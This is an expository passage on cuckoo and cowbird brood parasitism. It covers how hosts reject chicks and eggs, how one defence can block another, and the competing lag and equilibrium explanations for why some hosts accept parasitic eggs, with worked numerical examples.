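A host could also reject cuckoo chicks without recognising them. Reed warbler chicks leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, while cuckoo chicks stay for 17 to 21. Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, proposed that some reed warblers in the Czech Republic desert cuckoo chicks simply because the chicks stay too long. Parents there deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks (15.8%), when the chicks were 14.6 days old on average.

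In *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, Grim (2006) swapped reed warbler broods of different ages between nests, so that some parents had to feed chicks for longer than usual, typically by four or five days, and others for less time. Some broods had four chicks and others had one. Because a single chick needs less than half as much food as an ordinary brood, Grim could separate the effect of feeding time from that of feeding effort.

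| Brood | Nests | Deserted |
|---|---|---|
| Longer care, four chicks | 13 | 3 |
| Longer care, one chick | 14 | 3 |
| Shorter care | 30 | 0 |
| Normal length of care | 48 | 0 |

Parents deserted one chick as readily as four, so exhaustion does not seem to be the cause. No parents deserted a single chick that needed a normal length of care, so being alone in the nest was not the cue either. Parents deserted at 12.1 days on average, just after a normal brood would have left the nest. Grim suggests that hormones might set this time limit.

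He stopped the experiment after six desertions to keep more chicks from starving, so the rates are imprecise. Parents kept feeding in 21 of the 27 nests where care lasted longer than usual, which means the limit is strict in only some pairs.

A host that deserts after a time limit needs no template, so it cannot misimprint. The limit also does little harm in a normal nest, because reed warbler chicks always leave within 13 days. The parents deserted none of the 78 broods that needed normal or shorter care, but that sample is too small to exclude an error rate of about 4%. If 6% of nests were parasitised and parents wrongly deserted 4% of normal broods, desertion would be worthwhile only if the month of care it saves were worth more than about 60% of a brood.

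Cuckoos probably could not evolve to avoid this defence by leaving the nest earlier. Their feet are too weak to grip reed stems before they are 16 or 17 days old, and Grim argues that they already grow as fast as the hosts' feeding allows. He thinks cuckoos have used this population for only a short time, which might be why most host pairs still raise the chick.

#### How common chick rejection might be

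In his 2011 review, Grim argues that the misimprinting model does not fit most known cases. The model assumes that a bird breeding for the first time cannot reject, but first-year birds of many host species do reject eggs, and in most species tested a female's age makes no difference. The great reed warblers in Japan that led Lotem to his model are an exception.

The objection is weaker for chicks than for eggs, because little is known about how experience affects chick rejection. Even so, Lotem's model can explain only why hosts do not learn to recognise chicks, not why so few have evolved an inborn rule such as the reed warblers' time limit.

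Chick rejection may also be more common than recorded. Few researchers have followed cuckoo chicks until they left the nest, and those who stopped earlier would have missed desertions at two weeks. Parents can also bring a foreign chick less or worse food, which slows its growth without killing it. Grim reports that every recent study that looked for different treatment of foreign chicks found it. But researchers who expected it were probably more likely to look, so we can't infer from this how many hosts do it.

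### Cuckoo chicks that look like the host's

When hosts reject odd-looking chicks, cuckoo chicks that resemble the host's own are more likely to survive. Bronze-cuckoo chicks look very similar to their hosts' young, unlike common cuckoo chicks.

In 2024, researchers reported in *Science* that this process has helped to split bronze-cuckoos into separate forms, and they describe the work in a *Scientific American* essay, "Cuckoo Chicks Are Sleeper Agents in Evolutionary Arms Race". The little bronze-cuckoo and the shining bronze-cuckoo have each divided into several subspecies, which have their own hosts and produce chicks that resemble the host's. Because cuckoo chicks are hard to find in the wild, the researchers developed a way to take DNA from museum eggshells without damaging them.

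Two subspecies of the little bronze-cuckoo live in the same area of northern Queensland. One lays in the nests of the large-billed gerygone and the other in those of the fairy gerygone. They differ genetically, and each has chicks that match its host's. Because they live in the same area, distance cannot have kept them apart. Specialising on different hosts is a more likely cause of their separation.

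The researchers also found that cuckoo lineages that do their hosts the most harm, such as those whose chicks kill the host's whole brood, had split into new species more often than lineages whose chicks grow up beside the host's, and more often than cuckoos that raise their own young. This is consistent with chick rejection driving the formation of new species, but hosts of very harmful cuckoos also tend to evolve egg rejection, which could push parasites to specialise too. The bronze-cuckoos are better evidence about chick rejection in particular because their chicks differ from host to host.

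A parasite chick's resemblance to host chicks does not by itself prove that host rejection shaped its appearance. Grim points out that the two can look alike for reasons unrelated to parasitism, and that what looks similar to people may look different to birds. Close mimicry can also hide a host's ability to discriminate, as it does with eggs, because a host that would reject an odd chick may never encounter one.

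### How one defence can block another

Egg rejection removes most parasites before they hatch, which reduces the benefit of a defence against chicks. Britton, Planqué and Franks modelled this effect in 2007, and Britton extended the work in his 2009 paper. In the model, a host's fitness depends on the parasitism rate p:

w = 1 − ν + Rθ(1 − p) + R(1 − g)φp

Here ν is the chance that an adult dies in a year, and R is the number of young an undefended host produces when there are no parasites. As in Britton's rule for when a defence is beneficial, θ is a defended host's relative success in an unparasitised nest, φ is its relative success after a successful defence, and g is the chance that the defence fails.

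Each combination of defences has its own values of θ, φ and g, so each gives a straight line when w is plotted against p. The host type with the highest line at the current parasitism rate replaces the others. A richer habitat supports more hosts and therefore more parasites, but only until w falls to 1 and the hosts can only just replace themselves.

With values for reed warblers, accepting everything is best when cuckoos are rare, and rejecting eggs is best when they are common. At some parasitism rates, rejecting chicks or rejecting both eggs and chicks is better than accepting everything, but neither is ever better than rejecting eggs alone. This is called strategy-blocking. Cuckoo chicks never become common enough to make a defence against them worthwhile, however rich the habitat.

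The result reverses with values for superb fairy-wrens, and chick rejection blocks egg rejection. Britton attributes this to the fairy-wren's better chance of raising another brood after deserting, since the Australian breeding season is longer and fairy-wren eggs hatch sooner.

#### A worked example

The reed warbler figures show how the chance of nesting again can reverse the result. These numbers are illustrative and are not the ones Britton used. Suppose that 10% of nests contain a cuckoo's egg and that hosts behave as follows:

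- In a parasitised nest, an egg rejecter saves 1.75 of its four eggs on average, or about 44% of a brood. In 30% of these nests it removes the wrong eggs and the cuckoo hatches.
- A chick rejecter loses its brood to the cuckoo but can nest again. The second nest is worth 20% of a normal brood in one case and 60% in the other.
- Hosts make mistakes in 2% of unparasitised nests with each defence. A mistake with eggs costs 1.2 of four eggs, while a mistake with chicks costs the whole brood, less the value of the second nest.

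| Host's response | Average success if a second nest is worth 20% of a brood | Average success if a second nest is worth 60% of a brood |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Rejects eggs only | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Rejects chicks only | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Rejects both | 93.0% | 94.9% |

When a second nest is worth little, rejecting chicks but not eggs gains two broods in every 100 nests and loses about 1.4 through mistakes, so it is slightly better than accepting both. If the host already rejects eggs, only three nests in 100 still have a cuckoo chick, instead of ten. Rejecting chicks as well then gains only 0.6 of a brood, which is less than the roughly 1.4 still lost through mistakes.

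When a second nest is worth 60% of a brood, a host that rejects chicks already recovers most of what it loses to a cuckoo. Successfully rejecting the egg would save 62.5% of a brood, and this small advantage does not make up for the egg rejecter's mistakes and failures.

This example depends on chick rejecters making mistakes in unparasitised nests. If they made none, adding chick rejection would always be beneficial, though perhaps only slightly.

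#### The rare-parasite hypothesis

In 2006, Grim reached a similar conclusion without a model of this kind. He argued that birds in general already have the abilities needed to reject chicks, but that parasites are too rare to select strongly for rejection. Rejecting eggs makes foreign chicks rarer still, which slows the evolution of chick rejection. Grim later called this the "rarer enemy" effect, an extension of the rare-enemy effect.

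Blocking, as Britton describes it, prevents a defence from spreading, but weak selection can sometimes only delay it. In the example where a second nest is worth 20% of a brood, an error-free chick rejecter has an advantage of about 2.2% over a bird that accepts everything. At that advantage, a gene for chick rejection would take about 520 generations to spread from 0.1% to 99% of the population. Among birds that already reject eggs, the advantage would be about 0.6%, and the same spread would take about 1,800 generations.

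Grim's hypothesis predicts that hosts should evolve chick rejection, and parasites should evolve chicks that mimic the host's, mainly where hosts cannot reject the parasite's eggs. Bronze-cuckoo hosts fit this prediction. Superb fairy-wrens do not recognise the eggs of their main parasite, and gerygones accept the cuckoo eggs they encounter in nature, so both face cuckoo chicks almost as often as they are parasitised.

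Gerygones can remove odd eggs that experimenters add to their nests, but their cuckoos' dark eggs may be too hard to see inside a dark, domed nest. Grim suggests that the eggs may have evolved their dark colour to escape rejection, which would mean that cuckoos overcame the hosts' egg rejection before the hosts evolved to reject chicks. Accepting a cuckoo egg may also protect a gerygone's small clutch, because a second cuckoo that removes an egg might take the first cuckoo's instead of the host's.

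Only a few hosts reject foreign chicks but not foreign eggs, and most of the clearest cases involve bronze-cuckoos and their hosts in Australia and the Pacific. These hosts also share features such as domed nests and long breeding seasons, so it is hard to tell whether the failure to reject eggs or something else led to chick rejection.

The dunnock fits the prediction less well. It accepts cuckoo eggs, so egg rejection cannot explain why it also accepts and feeds cuckoo chicks. Grim points out that chick rejection needs stronger selection to evolve than egg rejection does, because rejecting a chick usually saves the host less. Parasitism of dunnocks may therefore be too rare for chick rejection to evolve but frequent enough for egg rejection, though this still doesn't explain why they accept the eggs.

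#### Defence portfolios

Hosts can defend themselves before a cuckoo lays, after it lays and after its egg hatches. In *Cuckoos versus hosts in insects and birds*, Kilner and Langmore (2011) called a host's combination of defences its defence portfolio and asked why some hosts have larger portfolios than others. They proposed that portfolio size depends on the balance between strategy-blocking, in which one defence makes another less worthwhile, and strategy-facilitation, the opposite effect.

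Recognising an adult cuckoo is an example of facilitation. Reed warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo, and superb fairy-wrens reject chicks more readily when adult cuckoos are around. A host that uses the riskier defence only after seeing a cuckoo makes fewer mistakes in unparasitised nests, and in the worked example those mistakes are the reason a second defence is not worthwhile.

If the first defence removed every parasite, a second would have nothing to do, and facilitation would not change that. Facilitation matters most where the first defence often fails but still gives the host some information about its risk.

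Britton knew of no host that rejected both the eggs and the chicks of its parasite, but he found no fundamental reason why one could not. His model predicts that rejection of both is most likely in species that produce many young over a lifetime and live in habitats rich enough to support many parasites. The Czech reed warblers come close, since they reject some cuckoo eggs and desert some cuckoo chicks. However, they reject eggs fairly infrequently, so cuckoo chicks are more common in their nests than they would be in those of strict egg rejecters.

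## The lag explanation: hosts have not had time to adapt

According to the lag explanation, dunnocks and many cowbird hosts would raise more young if they rejected foreign eggs, but they have not yet evolved to do so.

Davies treats lag as the first stage of a cycle. At the start, hosts reject no eggs and the parasite's eggs do not match theirs. Parasitism then favours hosts that reject, and rejection favours parasites whose eggs match better. After that, hosts may do best to accept the well-matched eggs, or the parasite may turn to a new host with no defence, and the cycle begins again.

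### Missing genes or slow spread

A host could have failed to begin evolving rejection because it lacks the necessary genetic variation, as Rothstein proposed for cowbird hosts. Alternatively, some birds may already carry genes for rejection, but parasitism may be so rare that the genes spread very slowly, as Davies and Brooke suggested for cuckoo hosts.

If a host population has no genetic variation for rejection, nearly every bird should accept, however common parasites are, and rejection should not increase from one generation to the next. If a gene for rejection is spreading slowly, rejecters should tend to have offspring that reject, and their share of the population should grow, faster where parasites are more common. The two cases can look the same for a long time, because an experimenter who tests 30 nests will usually find no rejecters whether the gene is absent or carried by one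 bird in a thousand.

A rough calculation shows how long a host might wait for the right mutation. A population of N birds has 2N copies of each gene. If a suitable mutation arises in each copy at a rate μ per generation, and has a chance of about 2s of escaping early loss, where s is the rejecters' advantage, the average wait in generations is

1 / (2N × μ × 2s)

Suppose that a change to a single letter of DNA is enough to produce rejection, that this change happens once in 100 million copies, and that the population has a million birds. At 5% parasitism, where s is about 3.3% for a reed warbler that makes no errors, the expected wait for a mutation that spreads is about 760 generations, roughly twice as long as the spread itself. With ten million birds, the wait is about 76 generations. If rejection needs several changes together, the wait could be far longer. A lack of genetic variation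 is therefore a more plausible cause of lag in scarce hosts than in abundant ones, unless rejection is genetically complicated.

### Cowbirds and their new hosts

As people cleared forests and farmed the land over the last two hundred years, brown-headed cowbirds spread widely through North America and must have met many host species for the first time. Shiny cowbirds have spread from South America through the Caribbean into the south-eastern United States.

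Lanyon's 1992 family tree of the parasitic cowbirds also suggests that some of these relationships are young. The cowbirds that use the fewest host species belong to the oldest lineages, and the two that use the most are the most recent. Lanyon concluded that specialists evolve into generalists. Davies points out that generalists could instead evolve into specialists, with a young parasite using many undefended hosts and specialising only as those hosts evolve to reject its eggs.

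If cowbirds began parasitising many of their hosts only recently, that would explain why acceptors are about twice as common among cowbird hosts as among cuckoo hosts in Davies's survey. But two centuries is 100 or more generations for a songbird. At the rate of parasitism in Missouri, a gene for rejection that began in one indigo bunting in a thousand could spread through the population in about 60 generations. A heavily parasitised host that still has no rejecters after two centuries is more likely to have lacked the gene than to be partway through a slow spread, unless parasitism was much lighter for most of that time.

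#### What a cowbird host would gain by rejecting

The lag explanation also requires that acceptors would do better to reject. Rothstein calculated that many cowbird hosts would, and in 1982 he concluded that their acceptance still looked harmful even after he allowed for all the likely drawbacks of rejection.

The small cowbird host used earlier to illustrate the spread of rejection shows why the case for lag is strong. At 28% parasitism, it averages 0.56 more young per nest if it rejects. If it lost one chick for each mistake in an unparasitised nest, it would have to make mistakes in 78% of those nests before accepting became better. A cowbird's egg usually looks very different from the host's, so mistakes that frequent are hard to believe.

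This calculation assumes that the host can remove the egg safely. If the host could only desert, its second nest would have to produce more than about 29% of a normal brood of 3.5 to be better than staying to raise one chick.

#### Old and new hosts

If hosts need time to adapt, those that have lived with cowbirds for longer should defend themselves better. Hosoi and Rothstein (*Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism*, 2000) tested this with published rates of nest desertion for 60 populations of 35 host species. They sorted the species by habitat because cowbirds prefer open country and rarely go deep into forest. Species that breed outside forests therefore have a long history of widespread parasitism, while forest species have met cowbirds in large numbers only since people fragmented the forest.

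Species from outside forests deserted parasitised nests significantly more often than forest species. Neither predation, the parasitism rate, the length of the laying season nor the relationships between species accounted for the difference.

They also compared species by how much harm a cowbird does to the brood. Among non-forest species, those that lose the most young to cowbirds deserted more often, but forest species showed no such relationship. A host that loses most of its brood to a cowbird has more to gain from deserting wherever it lives, so if both groups had already adapted, both should show the relationship. Davies considers this comparison perhaps the most convincing evidence for lag. But with 35 species spread over three kinds of habitat, there are few in each, and the comparison could have missed a weak relationship among forest species.

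The study is also about desertion, which may not depend on recognising an egg. Nearly all the hosts have eggs that are easy to tell from a cowbird's, yet Hosoi and Rothstein found that few or none desert because of the cowbird's egg. They suggest that the birds respond to seeing an adult cowbird. Experiments on prothonotary warblers fit the view that the egg itself is not the cue. The warblers deserted 60% to 70% of nests that received a cowbird egg, another warbler's egg or a die before laying began, but none of these objects caused desertion after that.

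Hosoi and Rothstein infer that egg recognition is harder to evolve than a greater readiness to desert the nest, and that a species that evolves recognition soon begins to eject cowbird eggs. A host that has lived with cowbirds for a long time may therefore have become readier to desert without yet having evolved egg recognition.

### Hosts that parasites have recently begun to use

Comparisons between species can only suggest what happened in the past, but when a parasite takes up a new host, researchers can follow the host's response from near the beginning.

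#### Magpies in Spain and Japan

Soler and colleagues studied magpies parasitised by great spotted cuckoos in Spain. Over nine years, parasitism rose from 40% to 60% of nests, and the magpies' rejection of poorly matched eggs rose by 28%. In Japan, where the common cuckoo recently began to parasitise the azure-winged magpie, researchers reported that rejection also increased over about a decade as parasitism did.

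These increases look like magpies evolving a defence against cuckoos, but individual magpies may have rejected more eggs because they met more cuckoos. When cuckoos became scarce at Wicken Fen, reed warblers began rejecting fewer eggs. Their behaviour changed about as quickly as the magpies' had, which was too fast for genetic change. Davies therefore thinks that the magpies' behaviour could also reflect plasticity.

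Selection alone could explain the speed of the Spanish change only under near-ideal conditions. Suppose rejection rose by 28 percentage points, from 36% to 64%. This range is the easiest case for selection, because selection changes a gene's frequency fastest near 50%. If a magpie generation lasts three years, rejecters would have needed an advantage of about 47% in each of three generations. At an average parasitism rate of 50%, even a magpie that rejected perfectly would gain that much only if a cuckoo normally destroyed nearly two-thirds of an acceptor's brood. That is a demanding condition because magpies can raise some of their own chicks beside a great spotted cuckoo.

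*An Experimental Test of Defenses Against Avian Brood Parasitism in a Recent Host* (Abernathy, Johnson and Langmore, 2021) cites a study by Martín-Gálvez and colleagues that found genetic differences between magpies that ejected model eggs and magpies that kept them. The study did not control for age, which affects rejection, so the size of the inherited difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, magpies have the genetic variation that selection needs, and selection could be increasing rejection while individual birds also adjust to the risk of parasitism. Testing the same marked females each year would help to separate these causes. If each female's behaviour stayed the same while the population's rejection rate rose, individual adjustment would be a poor explanation for the rise.

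#### Red wattlebirds and the Pacific koel

The Pacific koel is an Australian cuckoo whose chick evicts the host's young. It long used magpie-larks and noisy friarbirds as its main hosts in New South Wales. The koel and the red wattlebird both expanded their ranges and came into contact in the early 1900s. The first record of a koel using a wattlebird nest in Sydney dates from 1978.

Abernathy and her colleagues estimated that, by their 2016 tests, koels had parasitised wattlebirds for 38 to 86 years in Sydney, where the parasitism rate was 24%, and for 8 to 33 years in Canberra, where it was 4%. They put either a plain blue model egg or a spotted one painted to look like the host's own into nests of all three species. They counted an egg as accepted if it was still in an active nest after five days.

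| Host | History with the koel | Ejected the blue egg | Ejected the spotted egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wattlebird | Recent host | 3% of 35 nests | 4% of 25 nests |
| Noisy friarbird | Old host | 38% of 24 nests | 94% of 17 nests |
| Magpie-lark | Old host | 91% of 22 nests | 86% of 21 nests |

Friarbirds and wattlebirds are close relatives with almost identical eggs, and koel eggs closely resemble both. Friarbirds ejected nearly every spotted egg, though koels now rarely parasitise them at the study sites, so the difficulty of recognising the egg can't by itself explain why wattlebirds kept it. The different histories of the two species are a better explanation. The friarbirds' low ejection rate for blue eggs is puzzling. The researchers suggest that the colour was too unlike a normal egg for friarbirds to treat it as one, or that friarbirds have a bias towards blue eggs.

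Wattlebirds had already acquired another defence. When researchers placed a stuffed koel near nests, 6 of 10 pairs in Sydney swooped at it or attacked it, compared with 1 of 11 in Canberra. Overall, wattlebirds reacted more strongly to the koel than to a stuffed pied currawong, which is a nest predator, or a stuffed harmless parrot. The researchers used only one stuffed koel, so the birds may have responded to something peculiar to that specimen. But the result fits other evidence that birds learn to mob parasites. Young superb fairy-wrens that had never met a cuckoo began to mob a stuffed one after watching their family do so. A defence that birds learn from each other can spread within a lifetime, while egg rejection seems to have a genetic basis and takes much longer to spread.

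In published models, egg rejection takes a minimum of about 30 to 100 years to evolve. Kelly's model gives 97 years at a parasitism rate of 50% and 1,974 years at 2%. Wattlebirds lay only one or two eggs, and koels usually remove one, so a wattlebird that laid two eggs and always rejected the koel's would save one of its own. At 24% parasitism, its advantage over a bird that accepted koel eggs would be about 16%. A gene for rejection that began in one bird in a thousand would need about 27 generations to reach one bird in 20, or around 54 years if a generation lasts two years. In Canberra, at 4% parasitism, it would need about 190 generations.

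Missing variation and slow spread therefore both roughly predict the absence of rejection in Sydney. Only 60 wattlebird nests were tested, with ejection in two of them, so about one wattlebird in ten could be a rejecter without the experiment showing it. Both ejections were in Canberra, where rejection should have had less time to spread.

Selection on the wattlebirds may also be weaker than the parasitism rate suggests. Only 26% of koels in 38 parasitised nests survived to leave the nest, partly because koels often laid too early or too late. At least 41% of pairs in Sydney had one nest that escaped parasitism because they started it before koels arrived for the season. Abernathy and colleagues conclude that the wattlebirds have not had enough time to evolve rejection, but they also list low parasitism and the risk of mistakes as possible reasons. Repeating the same tests in a few decades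 would show whether rejection has begun to spread.

### The ages of cuckoo lineages

Few parasites have a known date of arrival, so Davies proposed estimating it from the parasite's genes. The common cuckoo is divided into gentes (singular gens), groups of females that favour particular hosts and lay distinctive eggs. If lag explains why hosts accept cuckoo eggs, the most recently separated gentes should have the least discriminating hosts and the worst-matching eggs. The gens that uses dunnocks should then be young.

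When Davies wrote in 1999, researchers had found no genetic differences between gentes. *Genomic architecture of egg mimicry and its consequences for speciation* (2025), by Merondun, Fossøy and colleagues, explains where to look for them. The team analysed the genomes of 298 common cuckoos and 50 Oriental cuckoos, a related Asian species. Their eggs were of 15 types. The background colour of the egg depends mainly on DNA that passes only from mother to daughter, while spots and other markings depend more on genes from both parents.

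Birds inherit their mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, and females also inherit their mother's W chromosome. A daughter therefore lays eggs of the same background colour as her mother's, whatever kind of cuckoo her father was. According to *Cuckoos* (2025), a news release from LMU Munich, whose biologists led the study, males mate freely with females of different gentes, and the rest of the genome is almost identical across Eurasia.

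Davies's test therefore cannot use most of the genome to date a gens, because fathers keep mixing it between gentes. Maternal DNA can show when two female lines separated, but the study also found that mitochondrial mutations linked to egg colour had occurred repeatedly. If separate female lines evolved the same colour independently, a gens recognised by its eggs may contain lines of different ages and have no single starting date.

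Even a well-dated female line may have begun to use its present host long after the line arose, perhaps as recently as last century. A host with a young line may also have had other cuckoos before it. The genomic study mapped the genes for egg colour and did not test whether the hosts of younger lines reject eggs less often.

Redstarts are small European songbirds that lay pale blue eggs. In Finland, the cuckoos that parasitize them lay plain blue eggs that match very well. Earlier work on maternal DNA estimated that these cuckoos' line and its Asian relatives split from other common cuckoos about 2.6 million years ago, and that the European blue-egg line split from the Asian one about 670,000 years ago. An old line with a close match fits Davies's prediction, but one gens cannot establish a trend.

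Dunnock eggs are blue, like those of the cuckoos that use redstarts, so the cuckoo species already has genes that would produce a better match. Because those genes pass from mother to daughter, the cuckoos that now use dunnocks could not acquire them by mating with a male from a blue-egg line. A blue-laying female would have to start using dunnocks instead, and as long as dunnocks reject no eggs, hers would do no better there than brown ones.

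### Koels and mynas

The Asian koel and the common myna in Bangladesh seem to be at Davies's first stage, since the myna seldom rejects koel eggs and the koel's eggs do not match the myna's. Mynas lay plain blue eggs, while koel eggs are larger and greyish-blue to greenish, usually with brown or black spots.

In an article for the British Ornithologists' Union, Nahid, Abernathy, Ranke and Liang describe a 2025 study of whether koels nevertheless choose nests whose eggs best match their own. They put up pairs of nest boxes, one with an entrance large enough for a koel and one that only a myna could enter. Some boxes held real myna nests, and others held dummy nests with quail eggs, which look like neither species' eggs.

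Koels laid in the dummy nests as often as in the real ones if they could get in and a myna was nesting nearby. They sometimes laid in dummy nests that were empty. The researchers modelled how the eggs look to a bird and found that myna eggs from parasitised nests looked no more like koel eggs than those from other nests did. Koels seem to respond to a host's activity rather than to its eggs, and this rule led some of them to lay where no bird would incubate the egg.

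The study supports one step in the cycle, that parasites gain little by matching their eggs to those of a host that does not reject. It does not show why mynas accept koel eggs. The eggs would be just as poorly matched if keeping them were a myna's best option, and the researchers did not measure how much a myna would gain by rejecting them or how long koels have used mynas as hosts.

### When "not yet" can be tested

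Lag can explain any accepting host if nobody knows how long the host has been exposed to the parasite or whether it could evolve rejection. A biologist can say that the gene for rejection has not appeared if no hosts reject, or that it is still spreading if a few do.

The same difficulty affects a result that Davies counts in favour of lag. Among hosts of the common cuckoo, a species' rate of rejecting odd eggs is unrelated to how often cuckoos now parasitise it or how easily it can remove an egg. This would be expected if many hosts had not yet adapted to cuckoos. But it could also arise if some species kept defences from earlier parasitism, or if researchers had not measured the most important drawbacks of rejection.

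Historical dates make the lag explanation easier to test. Around 1380, Chaucer wrote of the cuckoo as the murderer of the hedge sparrow (an old name for the dunnock) that raised it. If cuckoos have used dunnocks as hosts for at least 640 years, and dunnock generations are about as long as those of reed warblers, dunnocks have had at least 320 generations to adapt. At 5% parasitism, a gene for error-free rejection carried by one dunnock in a thousand in Chaucer's time should have spread to most of the population by now. Slow spread could still explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs if parasitism was usually much rarer or if the gene was rarer at the start.

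Missing variation is harder to rule out, since the necessary mutation may not have occurred. Breeding experiments or comparisons between relatives could reveal inherited differences in how readily dunnocks reject eggs, in which case this form of lag would no longer explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs. If researchers found no such differences, lag would remain possible, but they would still have to show that rejection would benefit dunnocks, since a species can also lack a trait that would do it no good.

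## The equilibrium explanation: accepting pays

The reed warbler calculation is an example of the equilibrium explanation. Below a parasitism rate of about 19%, a warbler that keeps a well-matched cuckoo egg has more young on average than one that tries to remove it.

That calculation treats the parasitism rate as fixed. But fewer young parasites survive when hosts reject parasitic eggs, so as rejection spreads, the parasitism rate falls and rejecting becomes less beneficial.

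### How the spread of rejection stops itself

In 1993, Fugo Takasu and four colleagues published a model of this feedback. It tracks the populations of one parasite species and one host species in a closed area, along with the share of hosts that carry a gene for rejection. As Takasu explains it, an acceptor raises none of its own young from a parasitised nest, while a rejecter raises some. Without parasites, rejecters do slightly worse than acceptors because they sometimes throw out their own eggs. The two do equally well at a critical density of parasites, which corresponds to the critical parasitism rate.

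If every host accepts at first, the parasites multiply until the hosts can support no more. Unless the host is scarce, this takes them past the critical density, so any rejecters that appear have an advantage and their share grows. But each new rejecter leaves one fewer nest in which a parasite can grow up, so the parasites decline and the rejecters' advantage shrinks. If nearly every host rejected, the parasites would fall below the critical density and acceptors would do better. From either starting point, the population moves towards a mixture in which acceptors and rejecters raise equal numbers of young on average.

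A simplified version shows what sets the share of rejecters. The parasite's numbers stay level when its surviving young replace the adults that die. At the critical density, this takes a certain number of acceptor nests, K. If the host has H nests in the area, the share of rejecters settles at

1 − K / H

A host with twice as many nests as the parasite needs ends up with half its birds rejecting, and one with ten times as many ends up with 90% rejecting. In a host with fewer nests than the parasite needs, rejection never spreads. The share of rejecters approaches 100% in very common hosts but cannot reach it, because the parasite dies out first.

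If rejecters do no worse than acceptors when there are no parasites, the critical density is zero, and the parasite always dies out in the model. A lasting mixture therefore requires rejection to do some harm in unparasitised nests. This kind of harm also mattered in Britton's model.

The model predicts that in a lasting mixture, the parasitism rate should equal the critical rate. The parasitism rate of reed warblers in Britain averaged about 6% in the 1980s. With the earlier reed warbler figures, the critical rate is 6% if rejecters make mistakes in about 9% of unparasitised nests. An error rate far from 9% would mean that the British warblers were not at this kind of equilibrium, or that the other figures were wrong.

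Takasu also argues that rejection spreads faster than Davies and Michael Brooke had calculated. They assumed a constant parasitism rate and found it would take several thousand years. In the 1993 model it takes less than several hundred years, because parasites that meet no resistance become common before rejecters appear. At a parasitism rate of 40%, a reed warbler that rejects would average 2.86 eggs and one that accepts 2.4. With that advantage, a gene for rejection would spread from 0.1% to 99% of the population in about 66 generations, though the advantage would fall as cuckoos declined. Takasu concludes that most cuckoos and their hosts are probably near equilibrium unless their numbers are visibly changing.

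This conclusion assumes that some hosts already carry a gene for rejection, so it does not rule out Rothstein's proposal that acceptors lack one. The model also leaves out migration. If acceptors keep arriving from areas without parasites, a heavily parasitised population could contain more of them than the model predicts.

### Hosts that share a parasite

In 1998, Takasu extended the model to a parasite that uses several hosts and prefers none of them. Cowbirds come closer to this than cuckoos do.

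Each host species has its own critical density, which is lower when the parasite does more harm or when rejection is easier. But all the hosts face the same population of parasites. If a host's critical density is below the actual density of parasites, rejection spreads until every bird rejects, and if it is above, every bird accepts. A lasting mixture of acceptors and rejecters is possible only in a host whose critical density exactly equals the parasite density, so at most one host can have such a mixture.

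In a made-up example, four hosts, A to D, have 100 nests each, and the area supports one cowbird for every 20 acceptor nests. If every host accepted, there would be 20 cowbirds.

| Host | Number of cowbirds above which rejecting is better | Final share of rejecters | Acceptor nests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| C | 9 | 20% | 80 |
| D | 14 | 0% | 100 |

With 20 cowbirds, rejection begins to spread in all four hosts. The cowbirds decline, and once there are fewer than 14, rejecters in host D do worse than acceptors and disappear. The process ends with 180 acceptor nests, which support nine cowbirds. Host D then accepts every cowbird egg because rejection by the other hosts has made cowbirds rarer.

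The number of nests one host has also affects the other hosts. If host D had 200 nests, it would support ten cowbirds by itself, and every bird in host C would reject.

Takasu suggests that this could explain why cowbird hosts are mostly either acceptors or rejecters, while cuckoo hosts are more often in between. Each cuckoo gens and its host form a separate pair, which settles at a mixture that depends on how common the host is. Davies and Brooke had explained the same contrast by arguing that rejection passes through the intermediate range faster under heavy parasitism. Takasu proposes checking his explanation against other brood parasites. If he is right, the hosts of other generalists should also be mostly acceptors or rejecters, and the hosts of other specialists should be more evenly spread.

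He also proposes a way to tell equilibrium from lag among hosts of the same generalist parasite. At equilibrium, the species that reject should be those with the lowest critical densities. If acceptors lack the genes for rejection, there is no reason to expect this pattern, because mutations are not more likely to arise in the species that would benefit most. Among cowbird hosts, rejecter species tend to be larger than acceptor species, which fits the equilibrium explanation if large birds can remove an egg more easily. However, large hosts also lose fewer chicks to a cowbird, which should raise their critical density. Body size is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what each host would gain and lose by rejecting.

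### Cape bulbuls and the Jacobin cuckoo

The Cape bulbul, a South African songbird, keeps the Jacobin cuckoo's egg in its nest, even though the egg is plain white and twice the size of the bulbul's own speckled brown eggs. Krüger (2011) argued in *Brood parasitism selects for no defence in a cuckoo host* that accepting the egg is the bulbul's best response.

Accepting a cuckoo egg is still very harmful to bulbuls. According to National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race*, an account of Krüger's twelve-year study, cuckoos lay in about one bulbul nest in five. Bulbuls have a 73% chance of raising at least one chick until it can fly, but only 19% if there is a cuckoo in the nest. The cuckoo often lays in flight, and the falling egg can crack a bulbul's. The cuckoo chick then begs more loudly and persistently than the bulbul chicks.

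A bulbul cannot easily remove the egg, which is too big to pick up or push out and has a shell too thick to pierce. It could instead desert and build a new nest, but later nests face greater risks. Predators attack about 20% of nests in August and about 90% in December, and the risk of parasitism rises from almost nothing in August to about 40% in November. *Breeding biology of the Cape Bulbul Pycnonotus capensis* (2004) likewise found that early nests succeeded more often than late ones.

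These figures allow a rough comparison of deserting and staying. Suppose that a replacement nest has a 40% chance of being parasitised, that a parasitised replacement has the same 19% chance of success as the first nest, and that an unparasitised replacement fails only if predators find it. Deserting is then worse than staying if predators find more than about 81% of nests. Predation exceeds that level late in the season but not in August, when hardly any bulbul nests contain a cuckoo's egg.

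These numbers alone make it less clear which response is better in the middle of the season. In Krüger's simulation, which used field and experimental data, accepting was always better. Some cuckoos lay too late for their chick to compete, and some cuckoo eggs never hatch, so a bulbul that deserts over a cuckoo egg sometimes abandons a clutch that was in little danger.

The equilibrium depends partly on the traits the cuckoo has evolved. If its egg were small and thin-shelled, ejecting it might well be worthwhile. The bulbuls defend themselves before the egg is laid, by attacking cuckoos that come near, which may be why the cuckoos lay in flight and time their laying so badly. A host that accepts every egg may still have an effective defence at another stage.

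### Splendid fairy-wrens and long breeding seasons

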